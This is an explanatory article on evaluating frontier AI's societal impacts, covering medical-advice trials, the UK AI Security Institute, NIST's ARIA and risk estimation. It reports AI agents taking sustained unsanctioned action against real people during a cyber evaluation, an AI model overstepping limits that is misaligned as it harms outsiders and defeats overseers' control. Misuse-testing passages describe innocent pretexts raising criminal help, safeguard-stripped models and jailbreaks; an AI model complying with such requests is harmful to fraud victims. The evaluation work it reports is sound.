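# Evaluating the Societal Impacts of Frontier AI

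## What capability tests measure and what they leave out

Societal impact evaluation studies how the use of an AI system affects people, groups and institutions. The systems here are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Capability evaluations, which are more common, measure what a system can do under set conditions, such as pass a medical licensing exam or find the bug in a program. They require a model, a set of tasks and a way of marking the answers. Studying impact also requires people, often hundreds of them, and sometimes months of waiting.

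In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) define evaluation broadly, as measuring and anticipating both how AI systems behave and how they affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. They also point out that "capability evaluation" means different things to different people. A developer or regulator who asks for one usually wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a company considering adopting the system wants to know whether it can take over a particular task.

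### Capability, propensity, exposure, effect and harm

Much of the confusion about capability tests comes from using one score to represent several different quantities, which a small incident helps distinguish. A New York Times report, republished by CNA Lifestyle as *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, described a chatbot that gave a user an emergency hotline number with too few digits to be real.

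*Capability* is what the system can do under set conditions. The same chatbot would probably have answered a direct question about the ambulance number correctly, so a capability test might well have found no problem. *Propensity* is how often a system shows a behaviour unprompted or under ordinary prompts, which in this case means how often it makes up a telephone number during an ordinary conversation about symptoms. *Exposure* is how many people meet the behaviour, and how often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*, OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, so a fault that affected one in a million of them would still reach some 300 people a week.

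*Effect on a person* is the difference the system makes to what someone believes, does or suffers, compared with what would have happened without it. A complete but wrong phone number could do more damage than one with missing digits, which probably has a small effect because the caller finds out at once. *Harm to society* is the combined result of such effects across a population or an institution, including how people react to them. For example, emergency departments may fill up with the wrong patients, or the public may stop trusting health information in general.

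Nobody can infer one of these quantities from another. A highly capable model that few people use may do less harm than a moderately capable one with a minor behavioral flaw and 300 million users.

### The three layers

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) gave the distinction the form that this field builds on. The Google DeepMind researchers borrowed the idea from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handle hazardous materials used to test each component separately and treat the combined results as a safety case for the whole system. That stops working once people and software interact freely, because accidents then arise from the interaction, even if no single part has failed. "Sociotechnical" in the title means that people and machines produce the outcome together.

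Their framework has three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators look at the AI system and its parts, such as its outputs or training data. At the human interaction layer, they look at the person using the system and ask whether it works for that person, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it has unintended effects on its users. At the systemic impact layer, they look at whatever the system is embedded in, which could be a hospital, a labour market or the natural environment. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

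The layers correspond only loosely to the five terms above. The capability layer also includes propensity, since many of its tests count how often a model produces bad output. Exposure has no layer of its own and is mostly covered under systemic impact.

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example throughout their framework. At the capability layer, an evaluator checks a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or uses a question set such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. These tests measure whether the output is true, but not whether it will mislead anyone. A realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false but misleads nobody. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure how credible the output is, and automatic scores for image realism agree poorly with what people find realistic. Even a good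 realism score would leave out the reader's prior beliefs and whether they trust the source.

At the human interaction layer, researchers show people real and synthetic material and record whether they can tell the two apart, or measure what people believe before and after seeing it. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) raises the open question of whether a user who gets false information from a system ends up misinformed or spots the falsehood. Experiments at this layer also reveal side effects that no test of the model could show. For instance, putting a warning label on some false items can make people more inclined to believe the items without a label.

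Some consequences appear only once a system is in wide use. To find out whether a population trusts the news less, or how much of what it reads is synthetic, researchers use repeated surveys, samples of what people read and watch, or comparisons between places with more and less access to a system. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. An evaluator would have learned very little about these events from an image-quality score for the generator, because they depended on who shared the picture and on newsrooms that ran the story before checking it.

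Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they could find up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and three quarters of them tested text output. Studies of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. That count is now three years old, and researchers have since run many more experiments with people.

### The medical decision trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford directly measured the gap between the first two layers in one of those experiments, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, and a panel of doctors decided in advance the right course of action for each. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain, most without medical training, and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to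 do, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance.

Some participants consulted a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. The rest formed the *control group*, the people who do without the thing being tested. They used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience. Participants were placed in groups by chance, and this *random assignment* distinguishes a trial from a survey of chatbot users. People who choose to ask a chatbot about a headache may be more worried, younger or sicker than people who don't, and any of these differences could explain a difference in how they fare. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so any remaining gap between the groups' results is due to either the chatbot or chance.

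According to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), when researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the correct course of action in 56.3% on average. People who used the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well as the people who used the models on both measures.

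The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% is a little over 60 *percentage points*, which is the difference between the two percentages. As a proportion of the starting figure, it is a fall of about 64%. The two measures differ much more when the percentages are small. A rise from 2% to 3% is one percentage point but also a 50% increase, and headline writers tend to use the 50% figure.

The trial's test of impact was the comparison between the two groups, not the 60-point gap. The *average treatment effect* is the mean outcome among people given the intervention minus the mean outcome among people not given it. In this trial, it was zero or negative. The model identified nearly every condition by itself, but people who used it did no better than people who mostly searched the web.

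Benefits and harms can cancel out in an average. If a chatbot kept one user in ten from making a bad decision and persuaded another one in ten to make one, the average treatment effect would be zero, just as it would be if the chatbot had influenced no one.

### Where the information went missing

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three points of failure. Users often did not know what information to give the model. Slight changes in wording produced very different answers. The answers often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users could not tell apart.

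Participants sometimes left out information the chatbot needed. One wrote of severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones. According to the New York Times report, about half of the mistakes seemed to start with the user in this way. The team read only around 30 conversations closely, so if the share comes from those, it is rough.

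Participants' wording could lead to bad advice even when they gave complete facts. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told the one who described the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but told the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a dark room.

The public is not solely responsible for these results. Bean asks whether users should have to know which symptoms matter, given that a doctor would ask. The 94.9% is also somewhat flattering, because in the test without participants the models received a text in which a doctor had already picked out the relevant details, and that selection is a large part of what medical training teaches. The models identified the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, even with the whole scenario in front of them, so the explanation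 that users held back a knowledgeable model fits the diagnoses much better than the decisions about what to do.

The trial used invented scenarios, a limitation that Ethan Goh of Stanford University raised with the New York Times. A person in real pain can say where it hurts when the chatbot asks, while participants had only a page of text to go on. Real patients might therefore do better, or they might do worse because they are frightened.

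### Whether newer models do better

All three models are old for this field. OpenAI told the New York Times that it has retired the version used in the trial, and that its current models are significantly better on health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. If that last figure is accurate, it is directly relevant to the gallstones case. But it comes from OpenAI's own data, as do the gains that Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reported for GPT-5.5 Instant. The article describes an OpenAI comparison in which a panel of physicians rated the model's answers above those written by other physicians. OpenAI had not published any of those results for outside review.

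Independent researchers have tested newer systems, mostly without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians, varying the circumstances to collect 960 responses. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on breathing problems. GPT-5.5 ranked first, but all three made major safety errors. The paper adds that such results do not establish that patients can safely use the models on their own, which is what the Oxford team set out to measure.

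The closest later trial with people is *SymptomAI* (2026). Its researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States to one of five versions of an AI symptom checker. They expected at least one version built to ask follow-up questions to outperform the version that let users steer the conversation, which addresses the weakness Bean identified. Because every group talked to an AI system, the trial can show which way of asking works best but not whether AI beats a web search. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with a 2026 model. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time.

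### Confidence intervals, and what a score is a score of

Another problem in comparing successive models is judging how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each chatbot on 112 cases. In one condition, GPT-4o scored 42.0%, GPT-5 scored 45.5% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 42.9%. These differences may be too small to show that OpenAI's models improved and then got worse.

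A *confidence interval* helps prevent that reading. It is a range around the measured value that accounts for chance variation in the sample. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. GPT-4o's interval ran from 35.7% to 48.2%, and GPT-5's from 39.3% to 52.7%. These intervals overlap so much that the scores are not good evidence that either model is better, though overlap alone does not prove the models equal. The proper check is an interval around the difference between their scores. Even a perfect score is uncertain. All three models got 28 out of 28 right in one category of cases, and the interval there still extended down to 87.7%.

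Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many people. If about half of each group in a trial succeeds, estimating the difference between the groups to within two percentage points either way takes roughly 4,800 people per group. Small studies therefore often report "no significant effect", which does not establish that there is no effect. The ChatGPT Health researchers found no significant effect of a patient's race or sex on the advice, but noted that their intervals did not rule out differences large enough to matter clinically.

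A larger sample doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is whether a measure captures what it claims to capture, and Mahdi criticises many AI benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, for lacking it. *External validity* is whether a result carries over to other settings. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues call this a major challenge because evaluators mostly work in controlled and rather artificial conditions. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further and argues that static benchmarks treat a model as an isolated predictor when its behaviour emerges from interactions among the model, its users and the society around them. Even readers who don't fully accept her argument can see a problem with the medical scores. A physician's rating of a chatbot's answer may be a good measure of the answer, but it contains no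 information about what the patient typed to get it or did after reading it.

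## How government institutes combine the two kinds of evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs both capability tests and experiments with people. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. It is the best-documented case of a government combining the two kinds of evaluation in one organisation, although its remit for studying society has changed several times.

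### The founding paper and the career-advice test

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four priorities for early evaluations. Dual-use capabilities were abilities with legitimate uses that could also help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. System safety and security concerned how easily people can get around a model's safeguards. Loss of control covered abilities such as deceiving human overseers. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.

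Societal impacts was the only priority for which the government said evaluators would have to work both before and after a model's release. It expected them to draw on usage data and incident reports but gave the institute no power to obtain either. Companies would share information voluntarily. The institute would not act as a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions.

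Three months later, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) replaced the list of harms with a definition. The societal impacts team would evaluate the direct impact of advanced AI on individuals and society, including how interacting with these systems affects people and which tasks people use them for at home and at work. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who is now the institute's research director, led the team. The same document defined evaluation in general as assessing a system's capabilities. That definition doesn't really fit the team's work, because testing a chatbot can't establish what people use it for.

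The document also described an early societal impact test, on career advice. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied the teenager's sex and, as a proxy for social class, the parents' occupations. They had a language model play the teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and recommend one main career. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time when the parents were affluent, compared with 13% and 74% when they were less affluent.

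The researchers chose careers because biased advice could plausibly cost a user money, a harm that many earlier bias tests had not tried to capture. But no teenagers took part. The test measured the model's propensity to give biased advice, and any effect on earnings is an assumption. The published figures come from a single example on an unnamed model and do not include the number of runs or an average across the other profiles. The bias can therefore be large, but it may not usually be that large. The institute had prepared the test as a demonstration for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and said that its demonstrations were not meant to be robust research.

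Another demonstration repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in image generators, using newer models. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes were still there. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still mostly produced pictures of people who did not look white.

### The change of name

The institute planned to follow this bias work with studies of real users, but a year later ministers took bias off its agenda. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the government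 also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focused on". In a letter the same day to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle gave examples of those priorities: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute had worked on weapons and cyber-attacks from the start. But "always" is hard to reconcile with the career-advice test or with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

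UK AISI continued to research AI's effects on people under other headings. *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six risk domains, two of which concern society. The Human Influence team studies how AI systems might manipulate, persuade, deceive or imperceptibly influence people. The Societal Resilience team, which was new that year, studies risks that emerge once many people and organisations use AI. Work on democracy also continued, and in September 2025 the Human Influence team published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

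The names changed again in 2026. A June job advertisement, UK AISI's *Research Engineer*, is for a Societal Impacts team that studies AI-enabled crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. In July, UK AISI described this team's work in nearly the same terms it had used for Human Influence a few weeks earlier. The institute seems to have merged its two society teams, but the older names are more useful for following earlier work. The institute belonged to the science department in 2024, but its official government page, UK AISI's *AI Security Institute*, now places it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister.

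### From choosing a risk to briefing ministers

According to the institute's agenda, blog and job advertisements, staff choose a risk, build a threat scenario, test models, study people, monitor real use and then brief the government. Fraud is a good example because it comes up in nearly every step.

When choosing which risks to work on, UK AISI considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government-backed body is the right one to work on solutions. UK AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* adds that the Societal Resilience team must be able to track, monitor and mitigate the harm. The team began with fraud and crime, over-reliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, and instability in financial markets. The added condition is sensible for a small team, but it probably favours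 harms that leave records, such as fraud, over the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" that the founding paper also proposed studying.

**Building a threat scenario.** A *threat scenario* sets out who might cause harm, how they would do it and where an AI system would help them. The Criminal Misuse team writes its scenarios with the Home Office, national security officials and law enforcement. It looks for points where a model gives criminals substantially more help than the internet or the dark web already does. The cyber team also works out which capabilities a model would need for each scenario and how much expertise the attacker would need. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* describes the institute's recruitment in 2026 for a team working on threat models for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

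This method works well when there is an attacker. It is harder to apply to emotional dependence, because a lonely user may come to depend on a friendly chatbot without anyone intending harm.

**Testing the model.** To test for criminal misuse, UK AISI and its government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from auditors. They reworded these requests to build a large dataset, which they ran on a range of models. Another language model then graded each response as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial answer. UK AISI acknowledges that these tests covered only text, only single requests and only whether the model complied. A model can comply and still give advice too poor to help a criminal. In early 2026 the institute published a newer framework for measuring how much text-based models can help in three complex fraud and cybercrime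 scenarios.

The institute has its best access at this step. Developers let it test several models before release and sometimes let it train them further, which helps researchers find the limits of a model's abilities. By 2025 the cyber team had more than 80 automated tests. Specialists also questioned models by hand, because the automated tests often failed to show everything a model could do.

Capability testing can also affect the public directly. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute has since changed how it secures its test environments.

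The Human Influence team mostly runs experiments with people in controlled settings, many of them randomised trials like the medical one in Oxford. It studies deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI, and influence that users do not notice. Persuasion is its largest topic so far. UK AISI's *Research Assistant*, a May 2026 job advertisement, also mentions a large study of whether people follow personal advice from chatbots and a study that tracked people over time as they formed relationships with human-like AI.

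Some of these experiments are capability tests that involve people. In one, a player acting as detective chats with another player, who has been told to be either honest or deceptive, and tries to work out that player's gender. Humans and a chatbot can play either role, so researchers can compare how well each lies and detects lies. The results measure the chatbot's capability to deceive, not its propensity to deceive or its effect on users.

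The obvious experiment for fraud is an *uplift* study, which measures how much better people do at a task with AI than with the best non-AI tools available. Researchers would give some participants a model and others only internet search, then have experts grade their work. The 2025 agenda lists such studies of criminal tasks as future work.

To monitor real use, the Societal Resilience team combines data on AI use with interviews, case studies and field observations. In April 2025, UK AISI advertised for a *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* to collect and analyse large datasets on AI usage and incidents. The institute has much weaker access here than at the testing step, because developers hold the conversation logs. Its main published monitoring work so far, a March 2026 study of the tools that AI agents use, avoids this problem, and the June 2026 advertisement describes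 similar work on publicly available agents. To learn what criminals ask chatbots, the institute planned to analyse usage data with developers and law enforcement, which requires the developers to agree.

**Briefing the government.** Research teams share findings with officials. According to UK AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a separate Strategic Awareness team uses technical findings to help the government prepare for the largest challenges from AI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which gives it a more direct route. On fraud, the Criminal Misuse team wants its results to help police decide where to put resources. It also tells developers where their models fail to refuse, so that the developers can retrain them.

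### Where findings get lost

A result from one step in the sequence often cannot be used directly in the next. The first difficulty is that trials with people take longer than the institute's tests of unreleased models, which have to meet a deadline. By the time researchers know how a model affects people, the developer may have replaced it, as happened with the OpenAI model version in the Oxford trial.

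The teams also measure different things. A high rate of substantial answers to criminal requests shows that a model will try to help. An uplift study could show whether the help works. Estimating how much fraud results would also require knowing how many criminals use the model and what they would have done without it. Some of that information is in the developers' logs. If any of these measurements is missing, the others can't be combined into an estimate of harm, however accurate they are.

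Secrecy adds to the problem. In 2024 UK AISI said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only some of its results. This policy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them. The 2025 agenda also leaves out the details of its dual-use science work. But outside researchers cannot check whether an unpublished test predicts anything about real use, and they rarely know whether a finding changed a decision because they cannot see most briefings.

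The institute published some of this evidence in December 2025, in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025), the report drew on two years of capability tests on more than 30 models, in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. It also included a survey of more than 2,000 British adults about using AI for emotional support. The report contains both kinds of evidence, but about different risks.

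### The American approach

In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme designed around the link between the steps. ARIA tests an AI application at three levels. In *model testing*, evaluators check whether the application has the capabilities and safeguards its developer claims. In *red teaming*, testers try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it under ordinary conditions and researchers look at what happens.

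The pilot used everyday tasks. One chatbot had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, another planned meals, and a third helped with travel. These tasks have little to do with frontier risks, but they suit a trial of the method because a chatbot that reveals the ending of a series breaks a clear rule and does little harm.

ARIA's main advantage over the British sequence is that all three levels test the same application. If a red team finds a way to break a rule, field testers can find out whether ordinary users come across it, which separates capability from propensity. British researchers may instead have a cyber score for one model and a persuasion trial on another. But the British work involves the most capable models, and the stakes are much higher than in a test about a television plot.

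The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of NIST, has a narrower job. Called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it, it tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and concentrates on national security risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its work with Britain has had the same emphasis. UK AISI lists joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and a joint assessment of the Kimi K3 model's cyber capabilities in July 2026. The US government thus has a programme for studying ordinary use and a centre for testing frontier models, but the two are at least as separate as the British teams.

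### Work between countries

Government institutes coordinate their testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its 2025 joint exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. In February 2026, ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, the network described where its members agreed on evaluation methods and which questions remained open. Members met again in Seoul in July to continue work on best practice. The network's public work in 2026 has mostly been about how to run evaluations, and it has not announced a joint study of how AI affects people in several countries. Such a study would be useful because dependence on chatbots may differ considerably between countries.

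Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) addresses societal questions more explicitly. Its chapter on societal resilience covers monitoring of the AI ecosystem, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The chapter follows others on developing and controlling AI systems, so the document treats monitoring and incident response as a research area alongside technical safety. The document is a plan for the field and does not measure how AI has affected Singaporeans.

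### What the UK institute publishes

The institute's dated list of blog posts gives a rough measure of how it divides its public output. UK AISI lists 41 posts for 2026 up to 26 October. Sorting them by title and one-line summary gives the following split:

| Main subject of the post | Posts |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI models, agents or safeguards | 21 |
| Studies of people using AI | 1 |
| Monitoring of real-world AI use | 1 |
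| Tools, partnerships, incidents, guidance and other news | 18 |

The study of people, a pilot with the government's new Future of Work Unit, looked at how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The post classified as monitoring was the study of agent tools. A few posts could be classified differently, but there would still be far fewer studies of people than tests of systems under any reasonable sorting.

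Even the Human Influence team's two posts in 2026 mainly concern the behaviour of models. One introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, based on how real users phrase the question. The other reports that the wording of a user's message affects *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. These tests are still relevant to societal impact because they use realistic user messages to measure tendencies that could mislead people.

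The count does not measure effort or importance. The institute can run its existing cyber tests on each new model and publish a post each time, while a large trial may take a year and produce one post. The institute calls its study of AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, the largest ever on the persuasive abilities of conversational AI, but it would count the same as a notice about a new partnership. The count also leaves out studies with no post of their own, such as those on personal advice and on relationships with human-like AI, both of which the May advertisement describes as complete. Nor can it include confidential tests, briefings to ministers or the number of staff working on each kind of evaluation.

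## From a capability score to an estimate of real-world risk

To estimate real-world harm from a score on a hacking or biology benchmark, an analyst has to work out who would attempt the act, which step stops them now, how far AI raises their chance of passing that step, what defences they would still face and how much damage would follow. The score is evidence about little besides the AI system's contribution, and it is only loosely related even to that. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark ties its scores to a concrete threat, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack by itself.

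### The risk formula

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and aircraft handle this sort of problem by breaking an accident into steps and estimating each one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has adapted their approach. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as:

*attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success*

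The number of attackers times the attempts each makes is the total number of attempts, so the formula shortens to attempts × probability × damage. "Expected" harm is an average over many possible years, in which a 1% chance of losing £100 million counts as £1 million. Adding up the results for every scenario would give the total risk, but nobody can model them all. SaferAI's example categories of attacker, target and method of attack produce 560 combinations, and its researchers modelled nine scenarios.

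Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose 200 scammers each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim £2,000. The expected harm is £200,000 a year. If a chatbot raises the success rate to 1.5%, the harm rises to £300,000. If the chatbot also saves the scammers enough time to make 100 attempts each, the harm is £600,000. An experiment that measured only the success rate would show a 1.5-fold increase when the harm had tripled.

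The probability of success usually depends on several steps, all of which the attacker has to pass. If there are four steps, and the chances of passing each one after passing those before it are 90%, 90%, 10% and 90%, the overall probability is about 7%. An AI system that made one of the easy steps certain would raise it to only about 8%, while one that doubled the chance of passing the hard step would raise it to nearly 15%. A model can therefore score very well on a test of something attackers already do easily and add little to the risk. Defences also affect this probability. For example, a bank that delays suspicious transfers lowers the chance of passing the last step, however good the scammer's messages are.

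The *uplift* of the previous section is the difference between two of these probabilities:

*uplift = probability of success with AI − probability of success with the best alternative*

Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds, calculated by subtracting the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. If the people without AI had no other help either, this calculation would credit the AI system with everything its users could have read on Wikipedia. Many researchers report the ratio of the probabilities with and without AI instead of the difference, which is convenient because the expected harm changes by the same factor as the probability.

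### The biology laboratory trial

Uplift is easiest to measure when researchers can watch people attempt the task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this for laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Leading models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, which raised concern that they could help beginners acquire dangerous skills. But a written test can't measure whether someone can carry out a procedure by hand over several days.

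The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without *safety classifiers*, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled a workflow with both beneficial and harmful uses. Participants had goals and equipment but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

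The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it, a measured uplift of about −1.4 percentage points. This is not good evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks, because one more success in the AI group would have almost closed the gap. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

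The interval is this wide because hardly anyone succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The low success rates reduced the trial's *statistical power*, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect existed. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

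Hong and colleagues therefore combined evidence from all five tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. This means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, if the statistical model and its assumptions are right. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. For the core sequence, they estimated that AI made success 1.3 times as likely.

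The 1.4 figure deserves less weight than a planned result would, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, once they knew that too few people had succeeded for the original comparison to be informative. Other results point in the same direction. On one task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and continue tasks more than it helped them finish.

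### What the trial rules out

The trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn an unsupervised beginner into a competent laboratory worker within two months. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence. The pooled estimate also makes it unlikely that these models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by much more than 2.6.

A modest effect is still quite possible, and whether it matters depends on the rest of the formula. A 1.4-fold increase in the success rate may be tolerable for a minor scam, but it is much harder to dismiss for an attack that could kill thousands of people, even if that attack was very unlikely to succeed to begin with.

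The trial also can't show what effect newer models have. Its most recent systems, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025 and reached participants only in the last weeks. AI companies have released several generations since then. People who have used these systems every day for another year may also get more out of them. The result applies only to novices. People with training can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so AI may help them more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a measure of the worst that frontier AI could do.

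Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials or set anything up, which made their job easier than an attacker's. They also could not ask another person for help or study at home, which made it harder. An AI system might have helped either more or less with the parts that the researchers left out.

The participants' behaviour may partly explain why the models' good test scores did not lead to more success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach more than reading about it. Heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful on the one task where the researchers could check. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think the models were helping them less, while people without AI became more convinced it would have helped. As in the Oxford medical trial, users struggled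 to get the answers the models were capable of giving and to spot wrong ones.

### Measuring help with fraud

To study AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime, UK AISI measured how useful models' answers would be to a criminal, because no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign people to defraud the public. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen et al., 2026) covers three crimes chosen with the help of police and policy experts: romance scams, in which the criminal pretends to love the victim and then asks for money; CEO scams, in which the criminal impersonates an executive to get an employee to transfer funds; and identity theft.

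The team divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two requests for each stage, making a conversation of 12 requests. A conversation can show how a model responds to someone who approaches the subject gradually, which a single blunt request can't. The researchers also varied the criminal's technical skill and wrote two versions of every conversation, one that stated the criminal purpose openly and one that gave an innocent reason, such as research for a security talk. They graded 20,088 combinations of request, model and settings across 14 models.

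Another AI model graded the responses on two six-point scales. *Actionability* measures how ready the material is to use. A 1 is a refusal, a 2 is generic information, a 4 is material that a criminal could use immediately, and a 6 is a tool that can do the work with very little human direction. *Information access* measures how far the response goes beyond what a web search would provide. A 2 is about as good as basic search results, and a 4 is detailed guidance that includes troubleshooting.

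Most responses scored 2 or lower on both measures (88.5% for actionability and 67.5% for information access). Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provided limited help to criminals who made little effort to get around the safeguards. This is fair as a description of the average response, but nearly a third of responses organised information better than the experts thought a search would, and 5.6% contained ready-to-use material.

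The average is also not quite the right measure of risk, because a criminal can choose which model to use. Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning someone had retrained them to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their responses were ready to use. When requests came with an innocent reason, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest predicted actionability score, at 3.26. The far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. Larger and newer models did not generally score higher. In this test, how readily a model complied mattered more than how capable it was, so a ranking by capability would have been a poor guide to which models helped criminals most.

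Giving an innocent reason raised scores by about one point on average. Simple *jailbreaks*, instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards, made almost no difference, although the team did not test sophisticated ones. The criminal's technical skill also mattered little.

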